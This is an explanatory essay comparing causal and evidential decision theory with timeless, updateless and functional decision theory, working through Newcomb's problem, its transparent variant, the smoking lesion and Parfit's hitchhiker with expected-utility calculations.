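# Do timeless, updateless and functional decision theory beat causal and evidential decision theory?

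## Newcomb's problem, the two standard theories and what it means for one theory to beat another

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) should choose given her beliefs and aims. Philosophers have long been divided between two theories. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. The two make the same everyday choices, but they can choose differently when something is correlated with the agent's act without being an effect of it.

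A newer family of theories grew out of that disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). Roughly, an agent who follows one of these theories evaluates her way of deciding instead of a single act, and allows for the possibility that someone has predicted it. Advocates hold that such agents end up with more than followers of CDT or EDT do, and that others cannot exploit them. To judge that claim, one needs to understand the two standard theories and the puzzle that separates them, and to be clear about what "more" means.

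### Expected utility and the two standard theories

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. In most of the puzzles below one dollar stands for one unit of it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o if a) is the probability of o supposing the agent does a.

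In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing after having fun is worth 5 to her, passing without fun 1, failing with fun −2, and failing without fun −8. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

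The student could also have reasoned badly. She could have noted that not studying is better if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also better if she is going to fail (−2 against −8), and concluded that she should not study. This is a mistake because whether she passes depends on whether she studies, so she may not treat "pass" and "fail" as fixed when comparing her acts. The states of the world in such a comparison have to be independent of the acts. As Schwarz sets it out, CDT and EDT differ over the kind of independence required. EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that learning of the act would not change the probability of the states, while CDT requires causal independence.

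The same difference appears in the formula as two readings of "if". In EDT it is ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

P(o | x, a) is the probability of the outcome given the agent's observations x and given that she does a. She treats her own act as one more piece of evidence about the world she lives in. In CDT the act enters as an intervention, for which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, borrow the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

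EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

To work out the effect of do(a), the agent sets the act to a in her model of the world, updates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest as it was. For example, seeing a barometer's needle drop makes a storm more probable, so P(storm | needle low) is high. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't affect the weather, so P(storm | do(needle low)) equals P(storm).

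Some causal decision theorists formulate CDT without Pearl's causal diagrams. This makes little difference to the puzzles that follow, because any version of CDT on which the agent's act has no causal influence on an earlier prediction gives the same answers.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. Her forecasts have been right 99% of the time, and she has now gone away.

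| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT asks how probable a full box is given each act. If she one-boxes, the predictor has very likely foreseen it, so the probability is 0.99. If she two-boxes it is 0.01. Her sums are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

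She takes one box. She would do the same with a less accurate predictor, because with these prizes EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A follower of CDT notes that nothing she does now can put money into the box or take it out. Let p be her probability that it is full. Since her act has no influence on the contents, the same p belongs in both lines:

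One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. Because the predictor can also follow this reasoning, she usually finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000.

Both agents calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether the probability of a full box should be different for one-boxing and two-boxing. One-boxers point out that people who left the $1,000 behind nearly always got the million. Two-boxers reply that the agent's choice can no longer affect the contents, so leaving the $1,000 only makes the agent $1,000 poorer. Many add that the problem happens to reward irrational people.

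### The twin prisoner's dilemma and the smoking lesion

Two other cases recur throughout the debate. The first is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent and her exact psychological twin must each cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever her twin does. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperating would be excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box.

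The theories disagree even when the resemblance is much looser, which matters because people do meet others who think somewhat as they do. In Schwarz's chapter, each of two prisoners can confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose the agent cares only about her own sentence and is 80% confident that her partner will do whatever she does. On EDT she stays silent, because her expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses. On CDT she confesses, because that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

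The smoking lesion problem, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, seems to favor CDT instead. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion causes people both to love smoking and, 99% of the time, to develop fatal cancer; people without it get the cancer only 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of CDT smokes, because smoking cannot give her cancer. EDT is usually thought to require that she abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though defenders of EDT contest this. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, the expected payoffs would be the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking.

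Many people want to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this combination has the highest average payoff, and neither standard theory recommends it on the usual reading. In both problems, something outside the agent's causal control determines whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand. CDT and EDT each recommend the same choice about the thousand in both problems. FDT recommends different choices, on the grounds that the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent decides but the lesion does not.

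### How philosophers divide

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the latest large survey of opinion, the PhilPapers Survey, in 2020. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,071 respondents gave a view on Newcomb's problem. Of these, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (A few endorsed more than one option.) Another 714, two in five of all respondents, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

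Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. A forum post titled *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* cites figures from the survey's site showing 73% of 48 decision theorists favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one, or about 35 people against 10. How much weight this lead deserves is disputed. Specialists know the arguments best, but the ones they know best are those their field has passed on to them. A convinced one-boxer wrote the post and concludes that the specialists are badly wrong.

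The survey also asked respondents which choice they would make, not which theory they accept, so the number of one-boxers doesn't measure support for EDT. Schwarz reports that when he taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were following EDT. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both boxes are transparent and the million is visible. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case, because the agent already knows what the second box contains and one-boxing would bring no further good news. The students argued for committing oneself to one-boxing, which is closer in spirit to the newer theories than to EDT. A classroom is weak evidence about the profession, but this one shows that people can one-box for reasons that neither standard theory captures.

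### What "better" can mean

Suppose a hundred committed one-boxers and a hundred committed two-boxers meet the predictor, and she is right about 99 of each. Ninety-nine one-boxers get $1,000,000 and one gets nothing, an average of $990,000. Ninety-nine two-boxers get $1,000 and one gets $1,001,000, an average of $11,000. The opaque box was full for 99 one-boxers and one two-boxer, and empty for 99 two-boxers and one one-boxer. Among people with the same box contents, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, even though they averaged $979,000 less overall.

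Both sides can accept every one of these figures and still disagree about who did better, because they use the word in different senses.

**Dominance between acts.** One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. If the states are "box full" and "box empty", two-boxing dominates one-boxing, which is the comparison within each group above. Yudkowsky and Soares object that dominance cannot be a neutral test between theories, because each theory has its own account of what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, and so its own notion of dominance. If we hold fixed the link between how the agent decides and the forecast, instead of the forecast itself, switching to two boxes makes her worse off. If we use conditional probabilities, abstaining "dominates" smoking in the lesion case.

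The example of the student who talked herself out of studying partly supports them, because it shows that a dominance argument is only as good as the claim that the states are independent of the acts. That doesn't make every notion of independence equally good. A causal decision theorist can offer separate reasons for holding fixed whatever the agent cannot influence, but she does have to offer them, since an appeal to dominance alone assumes that those things should be held fixed.

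One theory dominates another over a class of problems when its followers do at least as well on every problem in the class and better on some. Followers of different theories may find different amounts in the box even when they face the "same" problem. A claim of dominance has to specify the class, because no theory dominates over every conceivable problem. For any theory, one can imagine a predictor who pays only those who follow some other theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that such problems can always be built. Advocates of the newer theories restrict their claim to fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.

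**Higher expected utility by the prior.** The prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before she makes the relevant observations, and a policy specifies an act for each possible observation. One can rank policies by the prior, before the agent learns which situation she is in (ex ante), or rank her acts after she learns it (ex post). The two rankings can conflict when the boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. A policy of leaving the $1,000 is then worth far more by the prior than a policy of taking it, but once the agent sees the $1,000,000, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the second.

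Followers of CDT can accept the ex ante ranking. If they are able to precommit, that is, to bind themselves in advance to a later act, before the predictor makes her forecast, they will commit to one-boxing, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. They will not commit to avoiding smoking, because that would do nothing for their health. But they deny that the ex ante ranking still governs their choice if they have made no such commitment and the predictor has left.

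**Higher average earnings.** Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to measure a theory by the average utility its followers would collect if they faced a problem repeatedly. This measure agrees with the ranking by the prior when the prior fits the facts, but can differ when it doesn't. Suppose an agent believes the predictor is 99% reliable, but the predictor actually tosses a coin. One-boxing is far better by the agent's prior, yet one-boxers will average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. An average over several kinds of problem also depends on how common each kind is. Followers of EDT would earn more than followers of CDT in a world with many predictors and few smoking lesions, but they would not in a world with the proportions reversed, if EDT does require abstaining from smoking.

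**Not being exploitable.** An agent is exploitable when someone with no better information about the world can lead her into choices that lose on average or for certain. The standard example is an agent who will pay a dollar to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A, which leaves her with A again and three dollars poorer. The condition about information matters because losing a bet to someone who has seen the cards doesn't count against an agent's decision theory. Avoiding exploitation also doesn't guarantee high earnings, since an agent who refuses every offer can't be exploited but misses every good bargain.

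### What a newer theory could at most show

On most problems, the theories agree. If the act causes everything correlated with it, then conditioning on the act and intervening on it yield the same probabilities, so CDT and EDT yield the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares show that FDT also yields that choice when the act is correlated only with its own effects and the decision procedure that produces it. The student's exam is such a case if studying is correlated with passing only because it helps her pass. So are most everyday choices, such as whether to take an umbrella or which route to take to work.

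It follows that no newer theory could do better than CDT or EDT on every problem. Its advocates could establish at most weak dominance, meaning that its followers never do worse than followers of CDT or EDT within a stated class of problems, and sometimes do better. A single problem in that class where a follower of CDT or EDT comes away with more would refute the claim. The main results in *Functional Decision Theory* are that followers of FDT collect more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than followers of EDT in the smoking lesion, and more than either in a third case, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he foresees that she will pay him afterwards. If all three results stand, they show that followers of FDT sometimes do better. Showing that they never do worse requires an argument about the whole class, which can't begin until someone has specified which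 problems belong to it.

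## How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory choose

The newer theories came out of work on how an artificial agent should reason. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that the standard theories do not describe an ideal procedure for such an agent to approximate. They suggested two ideas that might lead to a better one: choosing a policy instead of a single act, and asking what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output.

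Both ideas took shape on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. He mentioned TDT there before publishing an account of it, and one reader complained that nobody else could know what the name meant. Wei Dai saw little hope that an account would be published soon. On 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai posted his own synthesis of the forum's ideas as *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Readers came to call his theory updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky posted a summary of TDT six days later and published a full paper in 2010.

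### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of his theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out. An abstract computation is a calculation considered apart from whatever performs it. Multiplying 17 by 23 is the same computation whether a child does it on paper or a phone does it.

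The formal theory starts from the causal diagrams behind the do(a) notation, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose two accountants in different cities add up the same column of figures. An observer who has not done the sum knows all about how each was trained and how each works, and she knows that nothing passes between them. One accountant's answer still tells her something about the other's, because both depend on what the figures add up to. A diagram of physical causes alone would treat the two answers as independent, given what she knows. To represent the connection, TDT adds nodes that stand for abstract computations and for the agent's uncertainty about their results, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory*. TDT also treats the agent's decision as one of these nodes.

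A follower of timeless decision theory draws a diagram with a node for the computation that will determine her choice. Arrows run from this node to everything that carries out or models the same computation. She updates the diagram on what she has observed. For each available act, she sets the node to that act, works out what changes downstream, and calculates the expected utility. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

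In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the node to both her act and the forecast, since the predictor worked out what she would decide. If she sets the node to "one box", the probability of a full box becomes 0.99, and if she sets it to "two boxes", it becomes 0.01. In the smoking lesion problem, the only arrow from the node leads to her act. Setting the node doesn't change her probability of cancer, so she smokes. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) claims that the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem, gives the causal answer in Solomon's problem (a puzzle built like the smoking lesion), and leads to mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

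None of these cases tests the step in which the agent updates, because the box is closed and she has seen nothing that bears on its contents. If she can see inside, updating matters a great deal, and UDT and FDT differ from TDT.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai asked his readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. Its input contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. The world is also a program, or one of several programs that the agent cannot tell apart, and S runs somewhere inside it.

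If S returns a certain output on a certain input, then every part of the world that runs S on that input receives that output. The choice also determines the output of any logically equivalent program, even one written in different code. A predictor's model of the agent may be such a program. No agent can trace all these consequences with certainty, so Dai assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition" which assigns probabilities to them, but he left open how it would work.

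McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set the rule out formally. Written in the same way as the formulas for EDT and CDT, it is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | S(x) = a) × U(o)

Here P is the prior, and S(x) = a means that the agent's procedure returns the act a when its input is x. EDT's formula has P(o | x, a) in the same place. In Dai's rule, the agent uses the observation x only to identify which of her outputs she is now choosing, not to rule out the worlds in which she would have observed something else.

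Choosing without updating need not mean ignoring evidence, as one of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that came up, a rule under which accurate probabilities score best on average. Suppose the first two balls are red. Her answer at that point affects her score only in the orderings that begin with two reds, and the next ball is red in three-eighths of those. She therefore says 3/8, as she would if she had updated. Her calculation still includes the orderings that begin with a white ball, but they contribute the same amount whatever probability she states now.

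Updating changes an agent's choice only if what she would do on one observation affects what happens in worlds where she observes something else. This can happen when a predictor works out what she would do on seeing x before deciding whether to let her see x. Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, another case of this kind, in which an agent must decide whether to pay after an unlucky coin toss, when her willingness to pay would have won her a larger sum if the coin had landed the other way.

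UDT and CDT can disagree even without a predictor with unusual powers. In LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her 100 and carrying out the threat costs her another 200. Bob has a fair idea of what she is like, and steals with a probability of 90% if she is the forgiving sort and 5% if she is not. By the prior, forgiving is worth 0.9 × (−100) = −90 and retaliating is worth 0.05 × (−300) = −15. Once Bob has stolen, a follower of CDT lets the matter drop because retaliation would only cost her another 200, but a follower of UDT retaliates because that is the better policy by the prior. Standard game theory excludes the UDT follower's policy because it counts a threat as credible only if carrying it out would be worthwhile when the time comes.

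#### The correction of 2010

Dai found a fault in his own rule early in 2010. Suppose someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows her number and must pick A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing if they pick the same one. Copy 1 considers what follows if her procedure returns a given letter on the input "1". If she assumes that copy 2 will return the same letter, both letters are worth nothing to her. If she assumes that copy 2 will return the opposite letter, both are worth $10, and she may as well pick A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and pick A too, so neither assumption gets them the $10.

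The same trouble can arise without a tie like the one between A and B, as a case in LessWrong's entry shows. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets her ask for $10 or $20. She gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Let r be her probability that she would ask for $20 in that other case, and suppose she treats this as independent of what she does now. Asking for $20 is then worth 20r, and asking for $10 is worth 10 × (1 − r), so she asks for $10 if r is below 1/3. If she reasons this way however the coin lands, she will correctly expect to ask for $10 in the other case and will get $10 every time, although she could have had $20.

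*UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on the theory's history, describes this as a game whose players are versions of one agent in different situations. The versions share the same aims, but they can end up with a combination of choices that no single version can improve by changing only its own choice, even when another combination would be better for all of them.

In Dai's corrected version, known as UDT1.1, the agent chooses all her outputs together. For a policy π, the rule is:

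EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

She finds the policy with the highest value and, on observing x, does what it prescribes for x. In the coin case there are four policies. Asking for $20 on both sides is worth $20, asking for $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. In the copies case, "A for copy 1, B for copy 2" and the reverse are each worth $10, and two copies that break the tie the same way will collect it. As McAllister notes, this calculation doesn't depend on any input, so the agent could in principle do it once, before observing anything, and then just look up the answers.

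In practice she couldn't. *UDT1.01* shows that the time needed to check every policy grows double-exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an agent who chooses between two acts ten times, and sees one of two signals after each choice, may have to act in any of 1,023 positions. That gives her 2^1023 policies, a 308-digit number. *UDT1.01* adds that an updateless agent still relies on a huge amount of information about her surroundings. Her prior has to contain all of this information from the start, and the theory does not explain where it comes from. UDT is therefore clearer as a standard for judging choices than as a method for making them.

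### Functional decision theory

Like TDT, FDT treats the agent as choosing the output of a computation, and like UDT, it does not have her update in the ordinary way. A decision function takes beliefs and aims and returns an act. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent should ask which output of the decision function she is carrying out would lead to the best outcome. To answer, she needs to know what else would be different if the output were different.

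Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly certain that the other also shows 7336. The calculators may differ in design, and neither influences the other, but they agree because they compute the same function. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function.

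Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what the calculator there shows, her note subjunctively depends on the calculator's output, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. Correlation alone isn't enough. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't subjunctively depend on each other, since buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. Subjunctive dependence can also be imperfect, because a cosmic ray can disturb a calculator and a predictor can misjudge an agent. A forecast that is right 99% of the time still depends on the agent's decision function, though less tightly than an exact twin's choice does.

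FDT uses this relation in the way that CDT uses causation. Side by side, the two rules are:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(act = a)) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) × U(o)

FDT(x) is a node in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of her decision function on the observation x. (The node's full name also includes her probabilities and her diagram, because the function takes these as inputs too.) The model therefore contains a reference to the procedure that uses it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless, since the agent can have a node for the output before she knows its value, much as someone can write "the sum of these figures" before adding them up.

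A follower of CDT intervenes on her physical act, so only the effects of the act change. A follower of FDT intervenes on the output of her decision function, so her act changes, and so does every forecast based on a model of that function. In the CDT formula, the agent conditions on her observation x, while in the FDT formula x is part of the name of the node she intervenes on. When a follower of FDT observes x instead of y, she sets FDT(x) instead of FDT(y) and otherwise leaves her probabilities alone.

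All this requires a diagram of what depends on the function, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory method for drawing one.

Given the diagram, the standard cases are straightforward. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT does the same calculation as a follower of EDT and takes one box. One might object that after this reasoning she is 99% sure that the box is full, so she should change her mind and take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can't suppose herself taking both boxes without supposing that her function returns "two boxes", which the predictor would probably have foreseen. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

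In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent one utility function if she has the lesion and likes smoking, and another if she does not. She can't tell which she has. Let p be her probability of having the lesion. Setting the output of the smoking-lover's decision function to "smoke" leaves p unchanged and gains her $1,000 if that function controls her act, so smoking is better by p × $1,000. They admit that an agent who doesn't know her own tastes is contrived, and they recommend that philosophers stop using the case. It is therefore more useful as an illustration of their formula than as support for their theory.

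The published formula sets the output for one observation at a time, as Dai's first rule did, so it would have the same problem with the two numbered copies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent compares policies, but that the difference does not matter for the problems in their paper.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

A variant of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, best shows the effect of not updating. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor, again right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first when the agent sees that the second is full. The agent comes in and sees the million.

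Followers of CDT and EDT both condition on what they see. If they see that the second box is full, they compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and take both. The predictor can foresee this, so they will nearly always find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

A follower of FDT sets the node FDT(full), the output of her function on seeing a full box. She also has to allow for what she would do on seeing an empty one. Let q be her probability that she would then take both boxes and get $1,000, rather than take only the empty box and get nothing.

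Suppose FDT(full) is "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor is right. She then forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, and the agent takes $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and leaves the box empty. The agent then faces an empty box, and her expected gain is q × $1,000. The total is:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Suppose instead that FDT(full) is "both boxes". With probability 0.01 the predictor wrongly expects one-boxing and fills the box, and the agent takes $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 the predictor is right, and the agent faces an empty box. The total is:

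0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints the first term of this total as "$110,00".) An agent who sees an empty box should take the $1,000, so q should be 1, which makes the two totals $990,010 and $11,000. A follower of FDT who sees a full box therefore leaves the $1,000, and she would do so whatever the value of q.

A follower of UDT1.1 reaches the same result by comparing whole policies:

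| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

A follower of FDT who can see the million still gives weight to the chance that the box is empty. This is odd, but it is why she takes only one box. If she added her observation to the formula and calculated P(o | full, do(FDT(full) = a)), the cases with an empty box would drop out of both sums. One-boxing would then be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she would take both boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares include this condition in one line of their working, but their general rule does not contain it and their calculation does not use it.) A follower of TDT updates before she compares outputs, so she does take both. Treating one's decision as the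 output of a computation is therefore not enough to justify one-boxing here.

An agent who stops updating will still take both boxes if she treats the forecast as fixed. Suppose a follower of CDT does not condition on seeing the full box and keeps her prior probability p that it is full. Taking both boxes on seeing it full still has an expected value p × $1,000 higher than taking one. To one-box, she has to let the forecast vary with her decision and also keep counting the possibility that the box is empty after she has seen that it is full.

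When an agent who follows FDT sees the million and considers taking both boxes, she imagines, oddly enough, a situation in which she is probably looking at an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They hold that her present reasoning is what she goes through when she sees a full box, and that the predictor has gone through it too, perhaps in a world where she never sees the million. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the more usual verdict that taking both boxes is rational because it is certain to bring $1,000 more.

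### How the three theories differ

UDT and FDT agree on the transparent Newcomb problem, and it is not obvious how far they are separate theories. Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on UDT, has remarked that Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT as an umbrella term and that UDT is the more concrete case. Their paper partly supports this. In it, they mention that some functional decision theorists hope to replace the do-operator with conditioning on statements about the function's output, which would give an evidential version of FDT.

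According to a comment by Soares quoted in LessWrong's entry, Dai does not accept FDT's reliance on causal-style diagrams and is waiting for an approach based on conditional probability. The same entry describes TDT as closer to CDT and UDT as closer to EDT, since Dai's first rule is the EDT formula without the observations. UDT is more concrete than FDT about what the agent should maximise, but the "mathematical intuition" that supplies its probabilities is as unfinished as the diagrams that FDT needs.

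| | Does the agent update on her observations? | What does she choose? | What does she hold fixed when she compares options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Yes | An act, as the output of her computation | Her observations, and whatever does not depend on that output |
| UDT | No | In the 2009 version, an act for the observation she has made; since 2010, a whole policy | Only her prior; everything correlated with the policy may vary with it |
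| FDT | No; the observation only determines which output she is choosing | In the published formula, an act; in the version its authors prefer, a policy | Whatever does not subjunctively depend on her decision function |

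## The case that the newer theories do better

Advocates of the newer theories have made claims of different strengths. Yudkowsky (2010) claimed that followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate a follower of TDT on a large class of problems if they could. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, says that CDT and EDT fail systematically on such problems and presents TDT as the alternative.

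Yudkowsky and Soares state the claim most carefully. They say that FDT "does appear to be superior" to CDT and EDT on problems that are fair in the informal sense given earlier, but deny that any decision theory outperforms all others in every setting. Since all three theories agree on most everyday choices, "superior" has to mean that FDT does as well as its rivals or better.

Their evidence is a list of cases, plus the fact that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They would like a formal test of fairness so that people could check the claim more systematically, and they admit that they don't know whether FDT is optimal or even how to define optimality formally. They also raise the objection that FDT's advice is odd enough that it might fail on some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. They reply that CDT is no less odd. In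 a deterministic world only one act is possible for an agent, so a follower of CDT who compares several acts is also imagining things that cannot happen. This answers the charge of oddness but adds no evidence that FDT does better on fair problems.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Followers of both standard theories do badly in the most important case on the list, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If she reaches the city, should she pay?

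A follower of CDT doesn't pay, because she is already safe and would gain nothing by paying. A follower of EDT doesn't pay either. She already knows that she is in the city, so all she would learn from paying is that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver nearly always notices and leaves them there. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Daniel Hintze's 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, for this result.

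A follower of FDT treats the driver's judgement as depending on the same decision function as her conduct in the city. She compares two expected losses:

If she would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

If she would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She pays, and the driver nearly always takes her. This result holds even if the driver is not an exceptional judge of character. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calculates that with a driver who is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is $300,700 for an agent who would pay and $700,000 for one who would not. With these stakes, being willing to pay is better whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

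Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome makes the payoffs identical. An agent who gets the lift and pays then has $1,000,000, one who gets the lift and keeps her money has $1,001,000, and one who stays in the desert has $1,000. The expected value becomes $990,010 for an agent who would pay and $11,000 for one who would not. These are the same as the values in transparent Newcomb for an agent who would leave the $1,000 beside a full box and one who would take both.

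Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that framing explains this, since the boxes draw attention to the money left behind, while the desert draws attention to death, and refusing to pay also means betraying someone who has saved one's life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But if paying seems right because of moral feeling, the intuition gives FDT less support than it first appears to. A follower of CDT who would give up more than $1,000 to keep her word also pays, so the driver takes her too. The case separates the theories only if the agent cares about nothing but her money and her life, and it is much less obvious whether such a person should pay once she reaches the city.

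### Acting as one would have precommitted to act

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. One starts from precommitment. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face a transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. Binding oneself takes foresight and can cost money. Suppose a lawyer in the desert offers, for $500, to hold the hitchhiker to her promise. A follower of CDT should hire him, while a follower of FDT gets the same lift without the fee.

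But the inference needs a further premise. A follower of CDT values the contract because hiring the lawyer changes what the driver expects. Paying in the city does not change the driver's expectations, so she can consistently want the contract in the desert and, if she never signed it, see no reason to pay in the city.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who uses a correct theory to choose a decision theory should choose that same theory. A follower of CDT who could change how she makes decisions would give up CDT for future problems but keep it for any problem of this kind already under way. They don't want to call a theory rational if its followers would abandon it as soon as they could. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT has this result and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational.

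The argument also depends on when the agent could have bound herself. Suppose the predictor makes the forecast on Monday, and the agent first gets a chance to commit to one-boxing on Tuesday, before she has seen the boxes. A follower of CDT declines, because the contents are already settled. A follower of EDT accepts, because committing is evidence that the opaque box is full. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 even if the predictor made the forecast before she was born. The rule "act as you would have precommitted to act" therefore gives the same advice as FDT only if the imagined commitment comes before every relevant forecast.

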